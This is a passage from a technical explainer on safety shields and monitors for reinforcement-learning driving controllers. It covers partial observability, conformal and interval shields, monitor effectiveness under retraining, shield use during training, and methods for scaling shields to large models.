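A shield can also account for uncertainty about the exact state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends an MDP with observations, such as the detector's output, that give only partial information about the true state. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given its past observations and actions, and restricts the controller to actions that are safe in every state on the list. If a person disappears behind a van, for example, the list includes every place they could have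 reached since then. The shield updates the list without using probabilities.

This works well if observations rule out most states. But a neural detector can miss a person almost anywhere, even if it rarely does. If every possible miss counts, observations can never rule out a person directly ahead, and the car can never drive. Newer methods therefore account for how often the detector is wrong.

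*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples with known answers. The perception network outputs a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

Scarbro and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a small robot in place of an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. The network had to recognise 15 states, which were the combinations of five sideways positions and three headings. They used 15% of the 5,500 camera images to set the threshold. They then measured the network's errors and calculated how the shielded system would perform over up to 30 steps.

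The aircraft was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a shield that trusted a single estimate. But it got stuck more often, meaning that no action was acceptable in all the possible states. At 95% coverage, getting stuck was rare, and the aircraft completed more runs than with the single-estimate shield. At 99% and 99.5%, the sets of possible states were larger and the aircraft was very likely to get stuck. A car could respond by stopping and taking another image, but only where it is safe to stop.

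The 95% guarantee applies to a single image. If errors were independent, the sets for 30 images would all contain the true state only 21% of the time. The guarantee also requires new images to resemble those used to set the threshold, but those came from random positions on the taxiway, while a shielded aircraft visits some positions much more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave the proof of safety, both for single actions and for whole runs, to future work.

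### Perception errors inside the guarantee

Scarbro and Mangal (2026) prove a guarantee in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They estimate the detector's error rates separately for each true state, so the rates stay valid if a new controller visits some states more often. Because the estimates come from a limited number of labelled images, they give each rate as a range instead of a single number.

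We can apply their numerical example to a car that is unsure whether the lane ahead is clear. From earlier observations, the probability that it is clear lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The detector now reports a clear lane. It does so with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the lane really is clear, and with probability 0.2 to 0.4 if a person is there. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability that the lane is clear is

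(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.87.

If driving on is safe only in a clear lane and the shield requires a probability of at least 0.6, the shield blocks the action because 0.54 is too low. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and let the car drive on.

If all the true error rates lie within their ranges, every action the shield allows is guaranteed to meet a stated lower limit on safety over a finite number of steps. The ranges contain all the true rates with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

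The first layer needs a lot of data because all the ranges must be right at once. If the detector never made a certain error in 300 test images, the upper limit on the rate of that error alone is about 1.2% at 95% confidence. With 15 states and 15 possible outputs there are 225 rates, and the method divides the permitted 5% chance of a mistake among them, which raises the upper limit to about 3%.

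Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four simulated tasks, including taxiing, and report that it improved safety over earlier shields. They assume the system's motion is known exactly, so the method does not address errors in the models of the brakes or pedestrians. The ranges also reflect only the conditions in which the images were collected. The true error rate may lie far outside its range during an attack, or in fog if all the images show dry weather. Engineers could set separate ranges for fog, but they would need labelled images of fog and a way for the car to recognise it.

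### A better driver with a less effective monitor

Developers might hope to assure a monitor once and then keep improving the controller. If the monitor prevents 75% of the crashes that the controller's hazards would otherwise cause, the crash rate is a quarter of the hazard rate. A new controller that causes half as many hazards should then have half as many crashes.

Terrosi and colleagues tested this reasoning in CARLA. They saved five successive versions of a driving network as it trained by reinforcement learning. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The normal level had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three doubled one or both numbers.

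They first recorded each trip without the monitor. If it ended in a crash, they replayed the same commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from ever reaching the hazard. The table compares the second and fifth versions of the network, which were the two safest without the monitor:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with monitor |
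|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

Without the monitor, the fifth version drove clearly better than the second at every level of traffic, but with the monitor it crashed more often. If a developer had measured the monitor's effectiveness with the second version and assumed it would be the same with the fifth, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

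Training can have this effect because it removes some kinds of hazard more than others. Suppose a controller causes 100 hazards over some distance. In 80 of them, a car ahead is in plain view, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes. In the other 20, something appears suddenly from the side, and the monitor prevents only 20%. It prevents 76 crashes in total, and 24 remain. If training then removes 60 of the 80 hazards with a car in plain view, the vehicle is safer because only 18 crashes remain, but the monitor's success rate falls from 76% to 55%.

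The vehicle becomes less safe only if the new controller also causes more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly. If training removes 60 easy hazards and adds 10 hard ones, the controller causes half as many hazards as before, but crashes rise from 24 to 26. A controller that learns to drive faster through narrow gaps might change in this way.

The experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it is. It used a single training run, and even the best version crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres without the monitor, so the results may not carry over to a mature system. Terrosi and colleagues give no margins of error, and the difference in normal traffic is tiny. The vehicle did become safer over the whole training, from an average of 0.256 crashes per kilometre with the first version to 0.174 with the fifth. The monitor also raised two to six false alerts a minute,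 which had no consequences in the experiment but could cause crashes on the road.

Retraining the controller cannot break a shield's worst-case guarantee, which holds for every controller as long as the shield's model is correct. But the risk of crashes that the model does not cover depends on the controller. If the model leaves out cyclists and a new controller drives closer to them, the vehicle becomes more dangerous even though the shield has not changed. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the controller and the monitor together whenever the controller changes. This takes far more testing than assessing them separately.

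### Training with and without the shield

Developers must also decide whether to activate the shield during training. An active shield prevents most crashes while the controller learns, but the training data then includes none of the crashes it prevented.

Suppose a controller estimates the long-term reward of each action, with every estimate starting at zero, and loses reward for every delay. Near a crossing, the shield always makes it brake, so its estimate for braking falls to −3. The controller never keeps its speed there, so its estimate for that action stays at zero. If the developer removes the shield, the controller will keep its speed near the crossing because zero is higher than −3.

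*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it, but says this is harmless if the filter stays on. Scarbro and colleagues mention that a developer may discard the shield once the controller has learned the best behaviour. That is reasonable only if the controller has also learned to be safe by itself, which the developer would have to test without the shield. A small penalty for each intervention can help by training the controller to avoid commands that the shield would replace.

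The action that the training program should record after an intervention depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms can learn only from their own recent choices, and for these *Safety Filtering While Training* requires the program to record the proposed action. Other algorithms can learn from anyone's actions, so the program may record the safe replacement as if an expert had demonstrated it.

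If a developer trains a controller without a shield and adds one later, the controller may keep issuing commands that the shield has to replace. The car then drives in a way that neither the controller nor the shield planned. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) avoids this by using the same safety filter during and after training. Because the filter intervenes while its robots are learning, they learn tactics that rarely trigger it.

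*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained under a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits itself. Many researchers have assumed that training under a filter limits how good a controller can become. The proof does not cover how long training takes or how the controller drives without the filter.

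Replacing the shield also affects the controller. In three of the five adaptive shielding tasks, the reward dropped temporarily after a shield update and recovered as the controller adapted. If a released car's controller no longer learns, it cannot adapt like this, so developers should test or retrain the controller whenever they change the shield.

### Models that are too large

Most ways to correct a wrong model make it larger. The parking shield's model describes the car and one pedestrian with four quantities: the car's position along its path, its speed, and the pedestrian's two coordinates. Halving the grid spacing for all four multiplies the number of states by 2⁴ = 16. If the shield could also steer, the model would need the car's sideways position and heading too, and halving the spacing for all six quantities would multiply the number of states by 2⁶ = 64. Combining five steering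 angles with the seven pedal positions would give 35 possible actions.

Uncertainty about the state adds to the problem. A shield that stores a table of sets of possible states needs up to 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 entries for the taxiing aircraft's 15 states, and more than a billion for 30 states. Scarbro and Mangal's method avoids such a table but has to solve two optimisation problems per state after every observation. For 10,000 states, that is 20,000 problems with about 40,000 variables each. Scarbro and Mangal report that the method with the full guarantee does not scale to their largest models. A variant that samples possible situations does scale to them, but they do not prove the same guarantee for it.

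**Splitting the model.** The parking system uses one shield per pedestrian, so nothing limits the combined risk or ensures that the shields will agree. Engineers can also divide the area. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds a shield from connected parts, each of which considers only a limited number of possible states. In a car park, each level could have its own part. A car must not enter a ramp at a speed that the next part cannot handle, so it may have to slow down at a boundary where a single shield would have let it drive on.

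For several automated vehicles, Pranger and Könighofer point to shields based on *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each vehicle's shield assumes that the other vehicles meet certain conditions, such as staying in their lanes, and guarantees that its own vehicle meets certain conditions in return. This avoids building one huge model of all the vehicles, but if one vehicle violates its conditions, the guarantees for the others no longer hold.

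**Computing the shield while driving.** A car needs safety values only for the situations it could reach in the next few seconds. If a pedestrian can move 1 metre in any direction in each half-second step, they can reach at most 81 positions (9 × 9) on a 1-metre grid in two seconds, while a car park of 50 by 100 metres has 5,000. Three pedestrians together have about 530,000 combinations of positions instead of 125 billion, so the shield might be able to consider them jointly. Calculating while driving could also let the shield use the latest information about the road's grip. Scarbro and colleagues recommend online calculation because the car will encounter only a small fraction of all possible sets of states.

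However, the shield cannot detect dangers beyond those few seconds, and engineers can no longer inspect the complete table before release. The calculation also has to finish within half a second. With 50 combinations of car position and speed, the three pedestrians would still give about 27 million states to evaluate in that time. The car needs a fallback in case the calculation runs late.

**Learning an approximation.** *Turning Safety into Competence* replaces the table with a neural network that estimates how safe an action is. When the controller proposes an unsafe action, the filter adjusts it in a fixed number of small steps to try to reach one that the network rates as safe. If that fails, a second trained network takes over. This filter can handle continuous speeds and steering angles without a grid. But its estimates may be wrong in situations that training did not cover, so engineers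 have to assure it like any other learning-enabled component.

Pranger and Könighofer describe a method that uses neural network verification to find the regions where the controller may act unsafely, then activates the shield and its exact calculation only there. This reduces computation as long as the controller stays the same. Retraining may move the unsafe regions, so engineers have to repeat the verification before they can leave the shield off anywhere.
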